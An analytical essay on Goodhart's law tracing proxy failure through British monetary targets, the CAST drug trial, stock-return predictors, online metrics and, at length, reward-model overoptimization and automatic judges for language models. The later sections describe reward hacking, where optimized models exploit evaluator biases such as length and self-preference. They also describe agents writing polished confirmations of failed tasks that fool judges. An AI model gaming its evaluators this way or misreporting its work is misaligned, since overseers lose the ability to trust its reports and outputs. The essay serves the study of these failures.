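Goodhart made his remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate whose relationship with incomes had been most stable until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the chosen aggregates. This prompted his line about any "observed statistical regularity", which he describes as a humorous, throwaway remark based on limited observation. In a later, stronger wording, which *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes from a 1984 reprint, the regularity "will collapse" rather than only tend to collapse.

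Choosing monetary aggregates for their stable records explains part of what Goodhart noticed. The aggregate with the most stable record had probably been lucky, so it should have disappointed people more than the others did. Even without that luck, though, it should on average have been at least as stable as the rejected aggregates. If the chosen aggregates became less stable than the rejected ones, something else must have contributed. Targeting an aggregate may have changed how people behaved, or the features that made it look stable under the old rules may have made it vulnerable under the new ones.

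Britain's M3 equation failed from the end of 1971, before M3 was even a secret target, so the dates don't fit the idea that targeting caused the first breakdown. Denis Healey, Chancellor of the Exchequer from 1974 to 1979, later wrote that the Bank and the Treasury had worked to undisclosed monetary targets since 1973. He announced the first public target in July 1976. However, the 1971 reform was itself part of an approach that gave the monetary aggregates more weight.

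It is also doubtful that the government chose its public target because of the measure's statistical record. Hotson (2010) argues in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that the targets never rested on a stable equation, drawing on official papers and his own time as a junior economist at the Bank. In 1977 two Bank economists reported internally that they could find no obvious simple equation for M3. Work published the next year showed that the relation for M1 had stayed reasonably stable, but the government kept its target for £M3, the sterling part of M3.

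Hotson's explanation is that £M3 was useful in arguments about public spending. Officials could break down its growth into government borrowing, sales of government debt, bank lending and flows from abroad, so a limit on £M3 was also a reason to limit the government's deficit. In November 1977 the Bank proposed a target for M1 as well. A Treasury official objected that one of its main attractions for the Bank's governor was giving the Bank more say over interest rates. In a later article, *Setting monetary objectives*, the Bank accepted that the accounts revealed little about causes, but said this did not matter too much "for the purposes of political economy".

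The targets did not constrain policy for long. In April 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government announced targets for several years ahead. Three months later it cut interest rates by a percentage point, although £M3 was growing faster than the target allowed. Further deregulation in the early 1980s made the equations for broad money unreliable again, and the government stopped publishing monetary targets in 1987.

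Goodhart and Hotson may be describing different choices, since Goodhart's account covers many countries in the early 1970s and Hotson's covers Britain's public targets from 1976. For Britain, though, the evidence suggests mainly that the regime changed and that policymakers then chose to target the aggregate whose observed correlation had already broken down.

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

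After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin too early in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that doctors often treated such beats with drugs. The number of extra beats served as a proxy for the risk of death. A doctor can count a patient's extra beats within a day, but must follow many patients for months to learn whether a treatment prevents death.

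The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether treating the irregular beats lowered the risk, using three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged that nobody knew whether it did. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, patients entered the main trial only if at least one drug suppressed their irregular beats by 80–90%. The investigators then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo, which let them see what happened to the goal when a drug had a large effect on the proxy.

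According to Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The difference is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were meant to prevent, was 3.6 times as high with treatment. The investigators stopped these two drugs in April 1989. They continued with moricizine until August 1991, then stopped that too because of excess deaths.

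A made-up example shows how a good predictor of death can be a bad target for treatment. Suppose half of all survivors have badly damaged hearts. Of these, 80% have frequent extra beats and 12% die within a year. Of the other half, 20% have frequent extra beats and 2% die within a year. Suppose also that the extra beats do no harm, so patients in the same half die at the same rate whether or not they have frequent extra beats. Then 10% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of the rest.

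A doctor who assumed that the beats caused this difference would expect a drug that stops them to reduce deaths from 10% to 4%. But the drug doesn't treat the damage, so the death rate stays at 10%. If the drug also causes a fatal rhythm in 5% of patients, the rate rises to about 15%.

This is causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Records of a million untreated patients would confirm the figures of 10% and 4% very precisely, and the doctor would only become more confident in the wrong conclusion. The winner's curse may have exaggerated how well extra beats predicted death, but removing the exaggeration would not have changed the sign of the drugs' effect. The treatment also did not have to push the beats to a level that doctors had never seen, since many patients in the old records had few extra beats. But none of those untreated patients had few extra beats because of a drug.

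Adjusting for other measurements would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. Echt and colleagues cite findings that irregular beats predicted cardiac death independently of how well the heart's main pumping chamber worked. Such an adjustment accounts only for damage that doctors have measured, and it cannot reveal the side effects of a drug that nobody in the data has taken.

Even data on treated patients can fail to reveal the harm. The drug companies had records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), these records gave no sign of the danger, but the trial revealed it when only 725 patients were on the drugs. Deaths during treatment can easily be blamed on the patients' heart disease unless a randomly chosen group without the drug shows how many would have died anyway.

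CAST counts against the proxy as well as the drugs. Patients had entered the trial because the drugs suppressed their extra beats, so the proxy looked good in the very patients whom the drugs put at risk. A safer way of suppressing the beats might have saved lives, and *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* gives this some support. It reports that the drugs multiplied the risk by 8.7 after one type of heart attack and by only 1.7 after another, and takes this as a sign that they were dangerous mainly when part of the heart was short of blood. But suppression of the beats can't be used to choose between a safe treatment and an unsafe one if both suppress the beats equally well.

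*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts how two philosophers of medicine interpret the case. Howick uses it to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. Holman thinks this interpretation leaves out the drug companies, and he sees the case as one of massive bias from industry sponsorship. If Holman is right, the failure was partly adversarial, because the companies that sold the drugs stood to gain if doctors accepted the proxy.

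Doctors later applied the trial's own result to patients unlike those it had studied. Most participants had recently had a heart attack, and few had received procedures to restore blood flow. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines nevertheless ruled out this class of drugs for many other heart conditions without relevant data. That caution may have been sensible, but a randomised trial in one group of patients doesn't establish how the drugs affect a very different group.

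### Predictors of stock returns

In one example from finance, dates help to separate the effects of selecting a proxy from the effects of using it. Researchers look for company characteristics that predict share returns, such as a low share price relative to the company's accounting value. To test a characteristic, they calculate what an investor would have earned by buying the shares that rank highest on it and betting against those that rank lowest. Researchers can choose from thousands of characteristics, and journals mostly publish those with impressive returns, so the winner's curse should be strong.

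McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of stock returns through three periods: the years the original researchers studied, the interval between the end of those years and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, average returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

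McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall, of 26%, as an upper bound on selection bias. The original researchers chose the predictor without seeing the data from the interval, so luck in the original sample can't inflate those returns. If nothing else had changed, the whole fall would be selection bias. But some investors may have read early drafts or found the pattern themselves, and their trading would also have reduced returns.

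Luck in the original result cannot explain the remaining 32 percentage points, because its effect has already disappeared. McLean and Pontiff attribute them to investors who learn about the predictor from the publication. These investors buy the shares it favours, which pushes up prices and lowers the returns of later buyers. The predictor then weakens because people use it, even if no company scores higher on it than before.

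Two further findings fit this explanation. Returns fell further for predictors that had originally earned more. Those predictors would attract more traders, but the winner's curse would produce the same pattern. Returns also remained higher where the shares were costly or risky to trade, which is stronger evidence because investors would find it hardest to remove the opportunity there.

Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated the selection bias directly from 156 published predictors and put it at 12%. Their reasoning, which resembles shrinkage, is that returns differ between predictors by far more than sampling error would produce, so most of the differences must be real. If the same 12% applied to McLean and Pontiff's predictors, 46 of the 58 percentage points would be due to something other than selection.

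Others doubt that so many predictors were ever real. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 of them with methods that give less weight to very small companies, and 65% failed the usual test of significance. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a statistical model that estimates all the predictors together, and found that most also worked in new data from many countries. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same predictor, because a pattern can be real among tiny companies but of little use to a large investor.

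The explanation for the later fall is also in dispute. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, examined 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the journals, so publication alone is evidently not enough to cause the fall. They suggest that obstacles to trading preserve the patterns elsewhere, in which case investors trading on the patterns could still have caused the American decline.

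Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios and keep those that had predicted returns well. After the original sample periods, these ratios, which nobody had singled out for publication, retained about half of their predictive power, much like the published predictors. This result is harder to reconcile with McLean and Pontiff's account. If predictors lose as much power without publication, part of the 32 points may come from general changes in markets, such as cheaper trading, or from investors who discover the same patterns on their own. This criticism weakens the upper bound on selection less than it weakens the claim that publication explains the rest.

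### A notification every seven days

Online companies that rely on fast metrics face the same problem as the school authority thousands of times a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop where specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities shared what they had learned about it.

One participant described how a proxy chosen from past experiments could fail. A company notices that changes that raise engagement on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60, so it uses day-7 engagement as its proxy. A team then starts sending users a notification every seven days, and the proxy rises because more people open the app on day 7. In the past, day-7 engagement may have risen because people liked the product more, which would still have been true on day 60. Now it rises because of a reminder, and no reminder is sent on day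 60, so engagement may not rise then.

The example resembles CAST because the team raises the proxy in a way that did not occur in the data. But it is an illustration rather than a case history, and Sigerson and colleagues give no figures. They use it to support their view that such proxies work well only for experiments of the same class as those that produced them.

They do cite real cases in which a company that decided by the early results would have made the wrong choice, because the later results were the opposite. When Facebook stopped sending some users its less relevant notifications, those users spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they spent more time on it than users who still received every notification. In another experiment, Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar content for some users. After a month those users were more active on most measures,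 with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active.

Past experiments can also cover too narrow a range. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large, good or bad. The experiments that run long enough to compare a proxy with the goal therefore tend to have modest effects. A new feature with very large gains in its first week may fall far outside that range, although a company optimising the proxy will look for such results. Companies are especially quick to stop changes that are obviously bad, so they know less about whether the proxy predicts losses as well as it predicts gains.

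Most participants preferred proxies learned from experiments to proxies learned from differences between users. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so the two are correlated even if raising this week's use has no effect on next year's. At the music service Pandora, researchers tested several methods based on such differences against a 21-month advertising experiment. The methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

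### Proxies that went on working

These cases are a poor guide to how often proxies fail, because people write about a proxy mainly when it fails in an interesting way. The workshop participants thought this leads published work to exaggerate how often early and late effects have opposite signs. In a study of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft's researchers could not find an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

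Those figures are reassuring only for moderate changes over short periods. The two-month result includes the two weeks of data, so the two results will agree to some extent automatically. An effect can also shrink a great deal without changing sign. At Pinterest, a new badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Sigerson and colleagues admit that systematic public evidence on long-term effects is scarce, because long experiments are expensive and companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

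We also can't estimate carry-over from these cases, because we would need a list of candidate proxies, including the rejected ones, and how each performed before and after the change. The British record allows a comparison of M1 with M3, but two aggregates are too few for a meaningful correlation. CAST tested one proxy with three drugs. The search through accounting ratios comes closest, since it includes thousands of unpublished measures, but it covers a market in which traders compete to remove any pattern they find. A hospital or a school has no such competitors, so its proxies could last longer or fail for other reasons.

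Hotson recalls that one equation, which related the public's demand for banknotes to consumer spending, kept working through the years when the others failed. He calls it the most robust of the Bank's equations for the demand for money. The Bank's statisticians used it only to forecast how many notes the printing works would need to produce, and nobody was trying to control consumer spending by printing fewer notes.

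## Reward models and automatic judges chosen for agreement with people

Developers of language models can repeat the whole process, from choosing a proxy to optimising it, as often as they can afford, whereas nobody can rerun the 1970s with a different monetary aggregate. They want answers that people would find helpful and true after careful checking. Because such checking is slow and expensive, they train their systems against reward models and use automatic judges to compare finished systems, choosing both for their agreement with people.

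### From human comparisons to a reward model

To train a reward model, developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people preferred get high probabilities.

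Developers then test the reward model on comparisons they held back from training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* puts agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, so developers don't expect an accuracy close to 100%. Finally, they use the scores to pick outputs by best-of-n or to train a model by reinforcement learning.

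Benchmarks and judges go through similar steps.

| Proxy | Selection step | Observed range | Optimisation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Keep the version with the highest held-out accuracy | Answers that annotators compared | Pick or train for high scores |
| Benchmark for reward models | Adopt the one that best predicted how well trained models turned out | Reward models and training methods in the validation study | Pick and tune reward models for a high benchmark score |
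| Automatic judge | Adopt the model and instructions that best match human verdicts | Answers and systems that people had rated | Pick, tune or train systems for good verdicts |

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality, such as length or a confident tone, can dominate the score.

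### True reward under a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this decline. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

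They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL distance from the original model. The gold score, relative to its starting value, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains erode. Both differ between the two methods.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. With best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is half what the α term alone would give, and the score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

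If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a KL distance of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. The gain disappears only at a KL distance of 25, which takes about 200 billion draws, so a developer could easily pass the peak but would not fall below the starting score.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL distance of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same distance.

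One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, and the gold model gave it −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about a pothole highest, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. That gap is a separate problem from the winner's curse and the edge of the observed range.

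They interpret α and β using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which α falls short of that slope would be regressional failure. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, because regressional failure with normally distributed errors could slow the rise of the gold score but couldn't reverse it. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

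Gao and colleagues trained their proxies, which were reward models of many sizes, on different amounts of data. They reported how each group behaved and did not select among the models, so the winner's curse plays little part in the curves. A developer who trained several reward models and kept the most accurate would face the same decline and would also start with a slightly inflated estimate of its accuracy.

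With better proxies, the gold score started to fall later in optimisation. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of collecting new comparisons during optimization, which extends the observed range as the model changes. If the coefficients stay the same and a developer retrains the reward model at k evenly spaced stages, the final gold score is higher by βd log k. The formula must fail for large k, since it implies that adding stages could raise the score without limit.

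### What more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models to find out how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws.

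The peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The square root fit clearly better than the plain logarithm only for the larger proxies. Under either formula, each doubling of the data raises the peak by no more than the previous doubling did.

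Their theoretical model explains why the growth is so slow. The true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The average gain over the original model can then be at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL distance. The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other answer, so the best one can do is to pick the best of those 2pM, and the highest of many normal draws rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

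Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL distance should grow with log(pM), because allowing a larger distance risks overoptimisation. But optimising the proxy they use to show that gains of this order are possible never reduces the true reward. That proxy scores every answer at its expected reward given the comparisons, so any answer outside the data gets the average score. This complete shrinkage removes the incentive to move towards answers nobody has compared. Real reward models extrapolate to such answers and can give them very high scores. The theory therefore limits what the data can support, but the decline in true reward beyond its peak must come from extrapolation.

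The experiments use the gold score to find the peak. A developer would not have that score, so the results show what perfectly timed stopping could achieve. The same language model wrote the answers in both the training comparisons and the test. Best-of-n and the second method, which gives more weight to high-scoring answers from a fixed pool, only select among that model's answers, so the experiments do not cover reinforcement learning.

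### Equally accurate reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons to examine how much the choice among equally accurate models matters. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they pretrained a language model from five random seeds and fine-tuned each result with five more, producing 25 reward models. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4% on held-out data, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

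These reward models disagreed much more about which output was best. For summaries and for dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different outputs, out of 16, more than half the time. Two random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models still agreed far more than chance. During reinforcement learning, their rankings of the model's outputs drifted further apart, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak. This is underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues also found in image classifiers, but here the optimiser itself produces the unfamiliar data.

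The winner's curse can explain very little of this. The best of 25 reward models would be about 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the average. Even if that lead were entirely luck, the winner's true accuracy would be about 71% instead of 73%.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* contains a more direct test of the selection step. Its five reward models differed only in random seed, and their validation loss, a measure of error on held-out comparisons, varied slightly. These differences did not predict which models would resist overoptimisation. A developer choosing by validation loss would have rejected the model with the highest loss, even though it resisted overoptimisation under best-of-n and others with lower losses did not.

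Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with the same validation loss to be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues' reward models ranged from little better than chance to good, while these five were nearly identical. Five reward models in one setting are also too few to show that the record never helps.

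If developers can't tell which reward model will remain reliable, they can use several. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores disagree. The experiments used a gold model, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were reversed to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimisation for up to 12,500 draws. The average did lead to overoptimisation with noisy labels, because one badly mistaken reward model can raise it. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

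In one example of this failure, a model trained against a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeated over and over that the airport was a major hub for domestic and international flights.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. Their ensembles did better than single reward models, particularly when the members had different pretraining seeds, but the members still shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the researchers optimised for factual accuracy and too long when they optimised for quality, and no member of the ensemble penalised these changes. An ensemble can detect errors that depend on the random seed, but not those that every member learned from the same data.

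The same problem affects attempts to check the result with a second reward model. When Eisenstein and colleagues used other reward models to score the responses that best-of-n selected, those that shared the first model's pretraining gave higher scores than those that did not. Checking with a model that has the same pretraining therefore makes the damage look smaller than it is.

Later work has mainly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation (2024)* gives one reward model three separate output layers and reports gold scores similar to those of three complete reward models. *UMM-RM (2025)* describes other designs, including averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions and routing each input to specialised parts of a single model. Like earlier ensembles, these designs can retain errors present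 in all the training data.

### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Developers can now choose from more than a hundred published reward models. Training a language model against each one would cost too much, but benchmarks offer a quick way to rank them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones.

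When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers, the correlation between their benchmark scores and the average quality of the answers they chose was 0.87. A developer who only wants to use best-of-16 on similar tasks therefore has good reason to trust the benchmark.

They also used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Before this training, the language model scored 54.1 on a set of downstream tests.

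| Reward models | Benchmark score | Quality with best-of-16 | Quality after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 matched to the language model | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 matched but deliberately bad | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 5 mismatched | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

"Matched" means the reward model came from the same family as the language model and was trained on similar prompts. The two quality columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

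The correlation between benchmark score and quality after PPO is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, calculated from the individual scores that Malik and colleagues published. Without the three bad models, which the researchers had trained on reversed preferences and no developer would consider using, it is −0.72. For the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 quality is 0.65. Even best-of-16 quality is a misleading guide to quality after PPO, with a correlation of −0.54.

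A developer who chose the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have got a language model scoring 54.5, hardly better than before training. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that ranked 13th of the 17 on the benchmark.

The reversal comes from the five mismatched reward models. Among the nine matched ones, the correlation is −0.26, but their results after PPO span only 1.2 points, so there was little difference to predict. The benchmark identifies bad reward models but can't usefully rank decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the published reward model.

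Some evidence suggests that the mismatched reward models failed because PPO moved the language model's answers outside the range in which those reward models worked. PPO started from the same language model that wrote the answers for the best-of-16 test. The three reward models from a different family were the best of the 17 at choosing among that model's original answers, and they did poorly only once training began to change those answers. Best-of-16 applies little optimization pressure, since it corresponds to a KL distance of only 1.8.

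This comparison doesn't isolate the strength of optimisation, however, because PPO also learns in a different way. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but scores them nearly equally gives a weak training signal. That would be a problem even inside the observed range, and it is unrelated to luck in selection. A cleaner test would train against the same reward models to several KL distances and compute the correlation at each. Malik and colleagues instead report the best checkpoint (saved version) from each set of training runs, which hides any decline after the peak.

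The winner's curse is a smaller problem here. With this number of prompts, sampling error in a good reward model's overall score is only about 1.2 points, while picking the top scorer lowered the result after PPO by about six points. Repeated use of a benchmark can inflate scores further. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on its predecessor, RewardBench, though much of that drop must reflect harder questions and four answers to choose from instead of two. Stronger evidence is that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for outside developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. They suspect that outside developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

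Two studies from 2026 also propose measures meant to predict training results better than existing ones. *Personalized RewardBench (2026)* tests whether reward models reflect the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-n and 0.37 with their ranking under PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. All these values are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the results do not show that the new benchmark is better or that prediction improves with stronger optimisation.

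*R-Align (2026)* studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on labels was only weakly related to how well language models did after training against them. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. Requiring sound reasons fits the view that a shared mechanism makes a proxy more robust, because a reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason may well fail on new answers. But a correlation this high can still be imprecise. If it came from six reward models, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.99.

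Choosing a benchmark this way repeats the selection step one level up, with benchmarks as the candidates and the quality of the trained language model as the goal. Each data point requires a complete training run, so samples are small. The winner's curse can therefore substantially inflate the chosen benchmark's measured correlation, even though it hardly affects a reward model's measured accuracy.

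### Judges validated on earlier systems

An automatic judge is usually a language model given a written rubric for grading answers. To validate one, researchers compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers, or its ranking of several systems with a ranking based on human votes. If the agreement is high, others use the judge on new systems without asking people again. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, used a large language model to judge the outputs of their trained systems, and cited earlier evidence that such judges correlate well with people. That evidence could not have covered these outputs, which came from optimising against reward models with known flaws.

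Agreement with people can drop on newer systems even if the judge works as well as before. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate at 0.95 with human ratings across systems that range from very weak to very good. If the newest systems differ only a fifth as much in quality, and the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation among them is about 0.52. This effect, called range restriction, makes the judge much less useful for deciding which of two leading systems is better.

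Malik and colleagues had a similar problem with reward models. They first generated the 16 answers with stronger language models, but so many answers were correct that the choice among them told the researchers little about the reward model, so they switched to a weaker language model. Their correlation of 0.87 is a fair result for that model, but it may overstate the correlation for a developer whose system already gets most answers right.

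Other errors grow when the systems being judged change. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges tend to favour long, fluent answers and answers they generated themselves. If longer answers were also better among the systems used for validation, a bias towards length would have increased agreement with people. The bias becomes harmful when developers start making answers longer to get higher scores.

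Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers from language models in their own family, using answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models did. Even this small bias could easily give a developer the wrong ranking of two closely matched systems if the judge is from the same family as one of them.

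Quinn and colleagues worked on judges for agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent may write a polished confirmation of a booking that failed, and a judge that reads only the record of the conversation may count the task as a success. They had a program repeatedly rewrite a judge's rubric and kept the version that agreed best with the true outcomes. On customer-service tasks, agreement on the validation data rose from 65.4% to 76.9%.

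These percentages match 17 and 20 correct verdicts out of 26, so the improvement seems to come from three cases. With only 26 cases, the standard error of each percentage is about nine points. If ten equally good rubrics had independent errors, the best would appear about 14 points better than average by luck. All the rubrics were tested on the same cases, so their errors overlapped and luck would produce a smaller lead, but the winner's curse could still account for much of the gain.

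On new tasks, the chosen rubric did not agree with the true outcomes significantly better than a generic judge did. It did let fewer failures pass (11.5% compared with 17.3%). Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many, but the difference is a third and comes from only three cases.

They are right, however, that overall agreement can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a judge passes 80% of successful attempts and 12% of failed ones. If half of all attempts succeed, the judge is right 84% of the time, and 13% of the attempts it passes are failures. If the developer moves to harder tasks where only one attempt in 20 succeeds, the judge's accuracy rises to 88%, but 74% of the attempts it passes are failures.
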